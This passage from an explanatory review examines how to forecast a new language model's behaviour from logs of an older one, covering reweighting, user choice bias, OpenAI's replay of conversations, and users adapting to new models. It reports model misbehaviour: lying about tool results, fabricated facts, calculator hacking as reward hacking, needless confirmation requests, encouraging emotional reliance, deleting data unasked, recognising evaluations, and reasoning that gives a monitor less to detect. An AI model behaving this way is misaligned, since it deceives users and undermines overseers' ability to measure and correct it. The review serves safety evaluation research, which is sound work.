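A developer can avoid the overlap problem by running the candidate model before release to generate fresh replies. Most of the improvement came from using these replies. Even without calibration, the cheaper judge's scores for them ranked pairs correctly 91% of the time.

Calibration mattered more for the size of the scores. The researchers had GPT-5 score a sample of the logging model's replies and used these scores to learn how to convert the cheaper judge's scores into GPT-5's, adjusting for reply length because model judges often give long answers higher scores. The 95% confidence intervals never contained the true average without calibration, but contained it about 95% of the time with calibration and a correction for uncertainty in the conversion.

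A conversion that works for one model doesn't always work for another. For the unhelpful configuration, the calibrated scores were too high by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking each new model with roughly 50 to 200 reference scores of its own. When GPT-5 is the reference, it can score a candidate at any time. When the reference is users' ratings, some users must try the candidate before the check can be done.

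The 94% therefore measures agreement with GPT-5 about replies to a fixed set of opening prompts. It does not show how well the method predicts users' ratings, or what users would type next.

Reweighting can still be useful when a system chooses among a few options. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, studied a chatbot that helps people interpret data from their wearable devices. At each turn, they reweighted the chatbot's choice of which tool to use, if any, and its choice between a brief and a detailed answer, but not the text it wrote. Because there were so few options, extreme weights were rare, and capping weights at 50 affected at most 0.29% of them.

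The log contained 280 rated turns from seven students, so the results are only suggestive. Always using a tool had the highest estimated overall value, but it did worse than never using one for users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. The lead also depended on how the researchers combined the scores. Never using a tool was slightly ahead both on users' ratings and on the other performance measures before they applied weights based on health literacy. They evaluated each turn given the conversation so far, so their estimate leaves out any effect that using a tool has on what the user asks next. They do not claim that it is an unbiased estimate of long-term value.

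### When users choose their model

So far, we have assumed that the old model's log accurately records how people judge its replies. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) study what happens when users can choose among models, as they can in many chatbot and coding products. A model's ratings then come from the people who chose it, and whatever led them to choose it may also affect their ratings.

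Suppose half of all readers like short summaries. They would rate a terse model 9 out of 10 and a thorough one 5, and the other half would do the reverse. If everyone picks their favorite, both models average 9 in the log. If the developer then gives everyone the terse model, its average falls to 7. Neither comparing similar texts nor using a log a hundred times larger removes the bias, because the short summaries in the log all went to people who like short summaries.

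Jin and Syrgkanis solve this by separating what a model would write from how people would judge it. The developer can find out what each model would write by replaying stored prompts through it, a method OpenAI has used to forecast how its own candidate models would behave. To find out how people would judge the responses, the developer needs a small experiment that randomly assigns each user a model.

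They prove, without using the log, that these two sources are enough to identify a model's value under five assumptions. For a given prompt, the value is the average score of the replies the model would write, with scores taken from the randomized users. Averaging over prompts gives the model's overall value. In the example, replay shows that the terse model writes short summaries, and the experiment shows that randomly assigned readers give those an average of 7, so the model's value is 7.

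A log can still reduce random error. The researchers tested this on 20 systems that summarize news articles, using real summaries, scores from a model judge, and simulated choices by four types of user. With 20,000 log entries, a method that used only the log estimated each system's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a typical error of 0.048. The typical error from the experiment alone was 0.109 with 100 scores and 0.060 with 800. A large biased log can therefore give more accurate estimates than a small unbiased experiment, but only the experiment's error keeps shrinking toward zero as data accumulate.

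Using both the log and the experiment gave the best results. One method learned from the log which features describe a summary compactly, then used only the experiment to learn how people score those features. Its average error was 0.020, but it was the worst of six methods at choosing the best system for each article, so how a developer should use the log depends on the decision being made. Jin and Syrgkanis advise confirming any deployment decision with a live randomized test.

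The theorem covers only models that took part in the experiment, which limits its use for forecasts before release. Those models' replayed replies must also be of kinds that the experiment's users saw. The same reasoning could extend to an unreleased model if its replies resembled those of the tested models, which is the overlap requirement again. For example, if no user in the experiment received a blunt reply, we can't learn from the scores how users would react to one.

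### What a feedback loop does to the assumptions

The developer can largely ensure that two of the five assumptions hold: that the experiment is really random, and that replay reproduces what the model would write in use, including the effect of any search results or stored memories it would have had. A feedback loop can make the other three false.

Reweighting assumes that each exchange is a single round and that the model's reply depends only on the recorded input and chance, not on anything hidden about the user. Jin and Syrgkanis state that this assumption generally fails in repeated or multi-round interactions. Suppose a user shares a poem, the current model praises it, and the user asks where to publish it. A blunter model would have listed the poem's faults, and the user might then have asked for help with revisions or left, but the log contains only the conversation about publishing.

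A developer could treat the whole conversation prefix as the input and evaluate only the next reply. This works for that reply because the log contains the model's entire input. But it also assumes that the mix of inputs in the experiment matches the mix on which the developer wants to evaluate the candidate. That assumption is hard to meet because the candidate would rarely have led the user to the same prefix.

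That assumption can fail for opening messages as well. Suppose the candidate would score 0.8 on arithmetic and 0.6 on everything else. Users have learned that the current model is bad at arithmetic, so only 5% of their requests involve it, and the candidate's estimated average is 0.61. If arithmetic rises to 30% of requests once people discover that the new model is good at it, the average becomes 0.66, even though both scores were right. A developer who knew the future mix of requests could correct for the change, but the current log doesn't contain it.

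The remaining assumption is that people judge the same reply to the same prompt in the same way in the log, in the experiment and after the new model's release. Someone used to a flattering chatbot may find plain criticism rude, then come to value it after a few months with a blunter one. Here too, randomizing single replies misses such slow changes. An experiment that kept people on the new model for months would capture more of them but would delay the forecast.

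A short-term forecast can still be useful despite these failures. People's habits and standards will mostly be unchanged on the day of release, so a good estimate should be most accurate for first replies in the first days of use. Bottou and colleagues similarly say their assumption that users and advertisers don't react is true only up to a point. They therefore recommend tracking other measures, such as human ratings of ad relevance, that may reveal harm before it appears in revenue.

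### What newer estimators change

*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) addresses the overlap problem without using reply probabilities. The method takes human scores for some of the old model's replies, and a set of replies from the new model that no human has scored. A model judge scores both sets. The estimate is the judge's average score for the new replies plus a correction based on its errors on the old ones. The correction gives more weight to old replies that resemble the new ones.

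To measure resemblance, the method converts each prompt and reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Optimal transport then finds the weights that minimize how far the old collection would have to move to match the new one. Two replies with the same meaning but different wording can have nearly identical embeddings, even if their token sequences have almost no overlap. In a simulation with 1,000 scored examples, methods based on probability ratios did poorly when the two models differed a lot, and the new method had the smallest error.

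The benefit depends on whether the embedding captures what people care about. If it places a flattering answer and a blunt answer to the same question close together, the method will use reactions to the flattering answer to correct its estimate for the blunt one. The method eases the overlap requirement, but it still relies on three assumptions that feedback could violate: both models receive prompts from the same distribution, each prompt gets a single reply, and the human scoring standard is fixed.

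In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) go beyond single replies to study agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks, such as shopping on a website. Importance weights are even less practical here, because they multiply across steps as well as tokens. The researchers instead train a world model on the old agents' records. It generates what the agent would see next, such as a new web page, based on what has happened so far and the agent's latest action. The new agent responds, and the two alternate until the task ends.

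Liu and colleagues report accurate rankings of agents on several kinds of task. The world model can simulate a new agent taking a path that no logged agent took, but errors may still build up from step to step, and the method deliberately keeps the simulation close to the logged data. The method also assumes that the starting situations, the rewards and the environment's response to a given action are the same for every agent. This is reasonable for a shopping site whose pages don't depend on which agent visits them. For a chatbot, the environment is the user, whose opening requests and reactions can change with experience.

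A developer could try to fill that gap with a language model that plays the user, but simulated users can reintroduce confounding. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) describes experiments in which language models simulated people under two conditions. The researchers asked the simulated people about things that the conditions could not have affected, so the answers should have been the same in both. Before any adjustment, the answers differed substantially between conditions, across models and datasets. They differed because the simulator infers from the situation what kind of person would be in it. If a prompt says that a chatbot has just criticized someone's poem, the simulator may play a worse poet or a more thick-skinned one. The developer would then be comparing two models on two different groups of simulated users.

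Bottou and colleagues proposed a way to include people's reactions. They assume that the company changes its system slowly enough that advertisers always have time to adjust, and that each advertiser has settled on the bid that earns it the most. Small random changes to the system then show how clicks and costs respond to a bid, so the researchers can estimate what a click is worth to each advertiser. From this they can calculate how bids would shift after a slight change to the system. The method needs no log from the changed system, but it needs a theory of what the system's users want. Advertisers plausibly want profit, while chatbot users have no single goal that is as easy to write down. The calculation also covers only very small changes, whereas a new chatbot model usually changes many behaviors at once.

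## How accurate are forecasts made by replaying old conversations through a new model?

Replaying logged conversations through a candidate model avoids the overlap problem, because the candidate writes its own replies. But the prefixes still come from conversations with the old model.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which compared forecasts made by replay with what the models did after release. The method, called deployment simulation, grew out of the "production evaluations" that Williams, Raymond and Carroll described on OpenAI's alignment blog in December 2025, and it uses refined versions of their categories of misbehavior.

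### From an old conversation to a forecast

The developer draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. For each message, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message and discards the rest. The candidate model then writes the next reply in an environment that imitates the real product.

An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior not yet on the developer's list, and the developer adds any it finds. Another language model, the grader, then labels each reply for every kind of misbehavior on the list. If it finds harassment in 20 of 100,000 replies, the developer forecasts the same rate after release. Once the candidate is in use, the developer runs the same grader on its real conversations and compares the two rates.

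The forecast is about what the model will do, not whether users will like it, so it doesn't depend on ratings or on who chose to give them.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on four of OpenAI's "Thinking" models, which reason in writing before they answer: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, some 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of the others. All came from users who let OpenAI train on their data. The sample left out business accounts, Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments and use through other companies' software. Because the forecasts and outcomes come from this sample, the results can't show how accurate replay would be for the excluded conversations.

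The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover content that OpenAI restricts, such as hate, sexual content and replies that encourage emotional dependence. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 they worked out afterwards what replay would have predicted.

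Researchers compared replay with two simpler methods. One uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations selected because earlier models had misbehaved in them. The other assumes that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the old one. This second method also uses the current log, but it doesn't require running the new model.

### Will a problem get better or worse?

Challenging Prompts cover nine of the 20 categories, so there were 27 changes to predict over three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these 13, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven.

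Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism. None of the models gave an unsafe answer in that category on the test, so the method predicted no change. Replay's only miss was for sexual content in GPT-5.2, where both methods predicted a fall but the real rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

On the 14 smaller changes, replay was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, which is not much better than guessing. Being wrong about a small change usually matters little to a developer, but the difference in accuracy between small and large changes matters when people cite the headline figure. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* lists among its key points that the simulation "correctly predicted error trends 92 percent of the time". That figure is 12 out of 13 and covers only large changes in nine categories. For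 large changes in all 20 categories, accuracy was 84%.

Only four of the 13 large changes came from the GPT-5.4 forecast, which the researchers made without seeing the outcomes, and replay got all four right.

### How often will it happen?

Predicting how often a behavior will occur is harder than predicting whether it will become more or less common. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases. The predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where going from 1 to 10 counts the same as going from 10 to 100. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a behavior that really occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or about 7.

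These figures are less impressive than they look, because some behaviors are common in every model and others are rare in every model. GPT-5.2's rates were therefore already a good guide to GPT-5.4's. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates, with a median error of about 1.5 for both.

The two methods were wrong in different places, as a selection of the categories shows:

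| Behavior, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Lying about tools means misreporting or inventing what a tool such as web search returned. Replay correctly predicted that the rate of such lies would triple. GPT-5.2's log gave no reason to expect this increase, which came with the new model. The researchers could detect it because they ran the new model.

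In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had looked something up. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what the developer wanted. GPT-5.2 did it in 11 of every 100,000 replies. Replay predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

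Their main hypothesis was that replay would forecast better than the old rates across all 20 categories, but the data did not support it. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual counts, so a lower score was better. Replay scored better in 11 categories but slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to replay about two-thirds of the time.

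The score gives more weight to common behaviors, so a few categories decided the result. Replay's loss on fabricated facts almost exactly canceled its large advantage on lying about tools, and calculator hacking put it clearly behind. Without calculator hacking, it would still have been slightly behind.

Replay outperformed the old rate more often in categories where rates changed a lot. Its forecast was closer to the new model's actual rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine that changed less. But the old rate is bound to be a poor forecast in categories selected for large changes, and nobody can select those categories before release.

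A developer can see in advance where the forecast differs from the old rate. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, the two differ by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them. For the other three, calculator hacking, fabricated facts and harassment, replay predicted lower rates but the real rates rose.

### Changes to the preregistration

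The researchers preregistered the GPT-5.4 study by publicly recording their forecasts and tests on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the replay environment more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the revised forecasts were blind to the outcomes.

After looking at the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes. One was in the code that turned Challenging Prompts results into rates, and fixing it made that method more accurate. The other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look like a much worse forecast than they were.

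| Version of the analysis | Replay against old rates | Replay against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of March 6 | Better in 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| Forecasts of April 20 | Better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| After both corrections | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

Replay never clearly beat the old rates, even in the April version, which still contained the copying error that favored it. Its advantage over Challenging Prompts narrowly survived the corrections. The test compares the actual result with all 512 combinations produced by keeping or reversing the winner in each of the nine categories. Of these, 24 favored replay at least as strongly as the real data did. Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing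 the outcomes.

The comparison also put Challenging Prompts at a disadvantage, because OpenAI did not design it to estimate rates. To convert its scores into rates, the researchers fitted a separate line for each category using only three earlier models. For help with nonviolent crime, the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 11.4.

### Where the errors came from

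After release, the researchers could also replay GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The prefixes then match those the model saw in deployment, so apart from chance, any gap between the replayed rate and the real rate must come from the replay environment. To measure the effect of old prefixes, they compared this replay with the original one, which used GPT-5.2's conversations. Only the prefixes differed between the two.

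Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay environment and the real product's. The researchers estimate that with a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main cause was that the replayed replies were generated with different software from the real product's, which they have since fixed. Tools remain a problem, because a web search run during the replay may return different results from those the user would have received.

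An environment error that affects both models equally cancels out when the developer compares two replays. This helps explain why replay predicted the direction of a change better than the rate itself, since the direction forecasts compared the candidate's replayed rate with the old model's. For example, replay underestimated GPT-5.2's harassment rate, which was 37.6 per 100,000 in replay and 56 in real use.

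A developer can measure that gap before release and try to correct for it. Raising GPT-5.4's harassment forecast of 36.5 in the same proportion gives 54, which is closer to the actual rate of 63.4. But the same method makes the sexual content forecast worse, lowering it from 92 to 81 when the actual rate was 110. The environment evidently distorted the two models' behavior by different amounts.

### Why old prefixes did limited damage

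GPT-5.4's own prefixes contain everything that changed after release: what people asked, what GPT-5.4 had already said, and how users responded to it. The difference between the two replays therefore includes much of the effect a feedback loop could have on a forecast in the short run. Even so, these changes never produced an error much larger than 2.5.

A different mix of conversations can't change the overall rate by a larger factor than the share of some kind of conversation changed, provided the model behaves the same way within each kind. For example, suppose a model misreports tool results in 1% of conversations that need a web search, and never in others. If those conversations grow from 10% to 20% of the total, the rate doubles, from 100 to 200 per 100,000. Replaying old conversations could therefore cause a tenfold error only if some kind of conversation became at least ten times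 more or less common. This is unlikely within a few weeks for an established product whose new model resembles the old one.

The limit is looser when a new model can do something its predecessor could not. If arithmetic rises from 5% to 30% of requests, as in the earlier example, the new model's arithmetic mistakes could be six times as common as forecast. A new product feature has no old prefixes, so the limit disappears. Williams and colleagues also warn that their results are not evidence that the method would withstand a sudden change in what models can do.

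The figure of 2.5 also comes from a single release, and from conversations one to three weeks after it. If people take months to change how they use a chatbot, the figure leaves out most of that change. The replay environment may also have hidden some of the effect. For example, if it suppressed calculator hacking, the rate would have been low with either set of prefixes, even if the new conversations really did provoke more of it.

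Each forecast covers only one reply, although the prefix may contain many earlier ones. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. This is mildly reassuring, but some behaviors may build up over a conversation. Replay predicted about a third of the real rate of encouraging emotional reliance, possibly in part because a different model had set the tone in the replayed conversations. The environment must also account for part of that error, since old prefixes alone never caused a threefold error.

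### Rates change even when the model doesn't

Williams and colleagues also tracked weekly rates of misbehavior while GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were in use. They compared how much the rates varied during each model's deployment with how much they changed from one model to the next. The median variation was larger within a deployment than between successive models. Variation between models was larger only above the 75th percentile.

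Users were only part of the cause. OpenAI also changed the system prompt and other settings during these periods, and the data don't separate the two effects. This variation complicates any forecast that treats a model's rate as a single number, because a log from December can give a different rate from a log of the same model in January.

The researchers sampled GPT-5.2's prefixes from a period of about seven weeks, hoping a longer period would average out seasonal changes. They now think using only the most recent conversations might have been better.

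This variation also makes it harder to measure feedback strength by comparing successive models. For many of these behaviors, the difference between two models was no larger than the changes that occurred while one model was in use.

### Can the model tell that it is a replay?

Replay works only if the candidate model behaves as it would with a real user. Models often recognize tests, and some may behave better when they do. To check whether replayed conversations look like tests to a model, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts of its own conversations into tests and real use. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved people trying out the model or getting help with schoolwork.

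A replay is harder to disguise when the model is an agent that edits files and runs programs. A single coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls, each depending on the state of files and servers at the time. The developer can't safely run an unreleased model on live systems, because it might do the damage the developer is trying to forecast.

For Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the researchers used another language model to imitate the tools' responses. They showed a model judge a real run and a simulated one, and asked which was real. At first, the judge picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the imitator a record of the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. After this change, the judge picked the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

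The researchers used this method on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, its rates of misbehavior were close to the real ones. Before its release, GPT-5.5 replayed the same tasks and misbehaved more in most categories. The researchers did not report GPT-5.5's real rates, so for agents they have shown that the simulation is realistic, but not that it accurately forecasts a new model's behavior.

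### Later use and criticism

OpenAI also replayed ChatGPT conversations through GPT-5.5 before releasing it, and published the resulting rates in the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *GPT 5.5* that the conclusion depended on which GPT-5.4 rates were used for comparison. GPT-5.5 looked much better on some behaviors and worse on others when compared with GPT-5.4's real rates, but the two models looked about even overall when both were measured in replay. The second comparison is fairer because errors in the simulated environment affect both models, whereas a reader who sees only the first can mistake those errors for progress.

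OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a fairer comparison, in which GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, ran on the same 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting data without asking, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. OpenAI describes the results as an additional signal about risk inside the company rather than a direct measure of safety for outside users.

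Two other findings in the system card make the improvement harder to interpret. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model's reasoning showed such awareness, it found a similar improvement of 57% fewer serious flags. OpenAI also found in tests that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, which the monitor relies on to identify misbehavior. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from less revealing reasoning rather than better behavior.

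When the same automated grader scores a forecast and the outcome, the two can match even if both are wrong. Williams and colleagues used the same grader before and after release. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would add 10 per 100,000 to both the forecast and measured rates. That is more than the total measured rate for some categories, and it would make the forecast look more accurate than it was.

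Outside researchers can't check the results on the same data because the conversations are private. They can replay public conversations instead. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that forecasts made this way were less accurate but still informative.

### New and rare failures

Replay can reveal behavior that is absent from the old log. When the researchers replayed GPT-5's conversations through GPT-5.1, their audit found calculator hacking without anyone having to design a test for it. They say this was the only significant new misbehavior that they know of in ChatGPT during the period. But they ran the audit after the fact, and finding one fairly common behavior is limited evidence that it would find others.

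For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehavior. The researchers calculated that a new kind occurring in about 3 of every 100,000 replies would almost certainly appear at least ten times in a sample of that size. They also assumed that the audit never misses a behavior with ten or more examples, but one success isn't enough to show this.

According to OpenAI, replay can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, so rarer failures need other methods. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Developers could replay more of the conversations in which trouble seems likely and adjust the estimate to account for this, but that won't help if only a new feature can trigger the failure.

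### What the developer had to have first

These results are evidence that a current model's logs can help predict its successor's behavior. With a better replay environment, every forecast for GPT-5.4 made from GPT-5.2's conversations would have been within a factor of about 2.5 of the actual rate. GPT-5.2's own rates, used as forecasts without any replay, were usually within a factor of two. For closely related models, in the first weeks after release, the old model's influence on the conversations did not make the forecasts useless.

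However, replay could predict the change in lying about tools only because OpenAI had already finished training GPT-5.4, which generated every replayed reply. Someone making a forecast before that training would have had only the old rates, which turned out to be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 or more in 11 of the 20 categories. The study did not test whether anyone could have used GPT-5.2's logs to predict those changes, or whether training on the logs helped cause them.

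## How much do users change when the model changes?

What users write depends partly on the model they are using. If a chatbot misses half of every long request, its users learn to send short ones. When a better model arrives, they may go back to long requests or try tasks they had given up on. Replaying old conversations through the new model doesn't capture these changes. Between two similar OpenAI models, the resulting errors were at most about 2.5-fold in the first weeks after release.

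To separate the effect of a new model from the effect of its users' new habits, researchers need people who do the same task with different models.

### Running each group's prompts on the other model

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment of this kind from December 2023 using DALL-E, OpenAI's series of models that turn written descriptions into images. The 1,893 participants each got one of three versions at random, without knowing which: DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 silently rewriting their prompts. Each person saw a target image and had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts to reproduce it as closely as possible. Everyone earned $4, and the top fifth earned another $8.

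People assigned to DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24% longer than people assigned to DALL-E 2 did, and the gap widened with each attempt. Nouns and adjectives made up almost the same share of both groups' prompts, so the extra words were not padding. The models were assigned at random, so they must have caused the difference in prompts.

Several weeks later, the researchers ran both groups' prompts on both models. They generated ten images from each prompt and measured how similar these were to the target, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The table gives the average similarity relative to DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts:

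| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

DALL-E 3 achieved 51% of the total gain with the old prompts. The rest came from the prompts people wrote after seeing what DALL-E 3 could do. On DALL-E 2, those prompts were not detectably better than the old ones, since the difference of 0.0020 could easily be chance (p = 0.56).

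The even split of the gain between the model and its users is uncertain. The model's share comes from running identical prompts on two models, but the users' share comes from comparing different people. The p-value of 0.024 for the users' share implies a 95% range of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, or 6% to 90% of the gain.

A developer who replayed DALL-E 2's logged prompts through DALL-E 3 would have forecast only about half of the improvement in scores. But the whole improvement was 0.19 standard deviations, so the forecast of DALL-E 3's score would have been off by only about 0.1 standard deviations. User adaptation can therefore badly distort a forecast of how much a model will improve while barely affecting a forecast of its score.

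A developer studying DALL-E 2's log would also have had little warning. Detailed prompts brought no measurable benefit on that model, so the developer could reasonably have concluded that detail was useless. Updating the old prompts with another model would not have been reliable either. When GPT-4 rewrote prompts, DALL-E 3 lost 58% of its advantage, because GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or changed what the person had asked for.

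The experiment tested one upgrade in a single sitting and offered a cash prize for matching a picture. People who use a chatbot for their own purposes may try less hard, but they also have months to learn.

### Do better models get longer prompts?

Jahani and colleagues also offer a simple theory of how much effort people put into prompts. They assume the quality of the result is 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the model's capability, s is the user's skill and x is effort. Each unit of effort reduces the user's payoff by k. The best amount of effort is then ln(θs/k)/(θs).

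The paper concludes that people put more effort into prompts for a better model, but its formula gives this result only while θs, the model's capability times the user's skill, is less than about 2.7 times k, the cost of effort. Careful prompts become worthwhile when a poor model becomes usable, but people can put in less effort when a good model improves. With a skill of 1 and a cost of 0.05, doubling the model's capability from 0.06 to 0.12 raises the best effort from 3.0 to 7.3, while doubling it from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the best effort from 6.9 to 5.2.

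ChatGPT users seem to spell out their requests less than they used to. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations that users chose to share publicly. The share of requests that left the desired action unstated rose by 14.9 percentage points. For example, someone who wants song lyrics translated might now paste them in without asking for a translation. Prompts also became more fragmentary and less polite.

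Šekrst and Karlić think users have learned how much the system can infer. Part of the change could instead be because fewer of the 2025 prompts opened a conversation (41.7%, down from 46.2%), and later messages can rely on earlier ones. That accounts for at most about 4.5 of the 14.9 points. The two samples also contain different people, which is a bigger problem because the newer users may write differently.

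*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) tracked the same users over time across about 140,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection gathered in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4. For each opening prompt, the study separated what the person wanted from how they asked for it. Regular users settled on two to four ways of asking within about five conversations, but they kept bringing new kinds of task, roughly two for every three conversations.

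When 246 people moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their prompting habits became less fixed. Their first prompts to GPT-4 differed from their last prompts to GPT-3.5 about as much as a beginner's prompts differ from one another. Zhu and colleagues caution that their data can't establish causes. These people chose to switch, and some may have switched because they wanted to do a new kind of work.

Old prompts don't always need changing. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes moving a working product from Claude 3 Haiku to Nova 2 Lite. Neither manual nor automatic rewriting produced a prompt clearly better than the one tuned for the old model. With some rewritten prompts, the model made fewer errors because it declined to answer more often, but this advantage did not carry over to a second test. However, the prompt was a standing instruction, and adapting it didn't involve customers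 learning from the new model's replies.

### New tasks take longer to appear

People can change their wording within minutes of starting to use a new model, as the DALL-E participants did, but they seem to take longer to change what they use it for.

In *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Melas-Kyriazi reports on developers at 500 companies that used Cursor's code editor between July 2025 and March 2026. Two much stronger coding models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, came out during that period. Weekly messages per user rose by 44%. At first, developers sent more requests of the usual difficulty, and they began sending harder ones only after four to six weeks. By the end, highly complex messages had risen by 68% and simple ones by 22%.

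The mix of broad task types changed less. Documentation grew the most, by 62%, while work on user interface styling grew by 15%. If Cursor counted these categories the same way as total messages, documentation's share of the total rose by only about 13%. A shift that small would barely affect the overall rate of misbehavior, unless the model behaves differently on hard requests, whose share grew.

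Use of OpenAI's Codex shifted more. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used a model to estimate how long each requested task would take an experienced person. The share of active users with personal accounts who sent at least one task estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. The share who sent a task of at least an hour rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

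Better models are only one possible cause. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June, so many of the people in the May figures were new. OpenAI also released desktop apps and opened Codex to free accounts, and anyone who sends more requests has more chances to send a long one. So we can't tell from these figures how much a given user changed in response to a given model. But they do show that a kind of request can go from rare to ordinary in five months, so logs that old may contain few examples of requests that are now common.

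Employers can also change habits quickly. Codex produced almost none of the AI output of OpenAI's legal, recruiting and similar staff in January 2026, and about 20% in early April. Its share reached roughly 75% within another month, during a company campaign that included training sessions.

New features produce the largest proportional changes in usage. In its *Economic Index report*, Anthropic (2025) found that searches of electronic sources and databases rose about 16-fold, from 0.03% to 0.49% of usage, probably because Claude had gained web search. Internet research tasks rose about 90-fold, from 0.003% to 0.27%, after a research mode appeared. Both tasks remained under half a percent of usage, so these increases would hardly affect a forecast of hate speech, but they could badly distort a forecast of how often the model misreports search results.

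### How users and models affect each other within a conversation

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after the first prompt. They recruited 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots for a 2023 study. Each person talked to four versions of Meta's Llama, some of which the researchers had trained further on the 2023 ratings. The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's demographic details and written preferences.

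An automated grader scored every message for sycophancy, meaning flattery, unwarranted agreement and similar behavior. The researchers then predicted each side's score from the other side's previous message, while accounting for its own previous score. They did the same for relationship-seeking, in which one side treats the other as a friend. The table shows how much one side's score rose or fell for each extra point in the other's previous message, on a scale of 1 to 10:

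| Trait and direction | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, model to user | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| Sycophancy, user to model | 0.151 | −0.084 |
| Relationship-seeking, model to user | 0.074 | −0.016 |
| Relationship-seeking, user to model | 0.139 | −0.084 |

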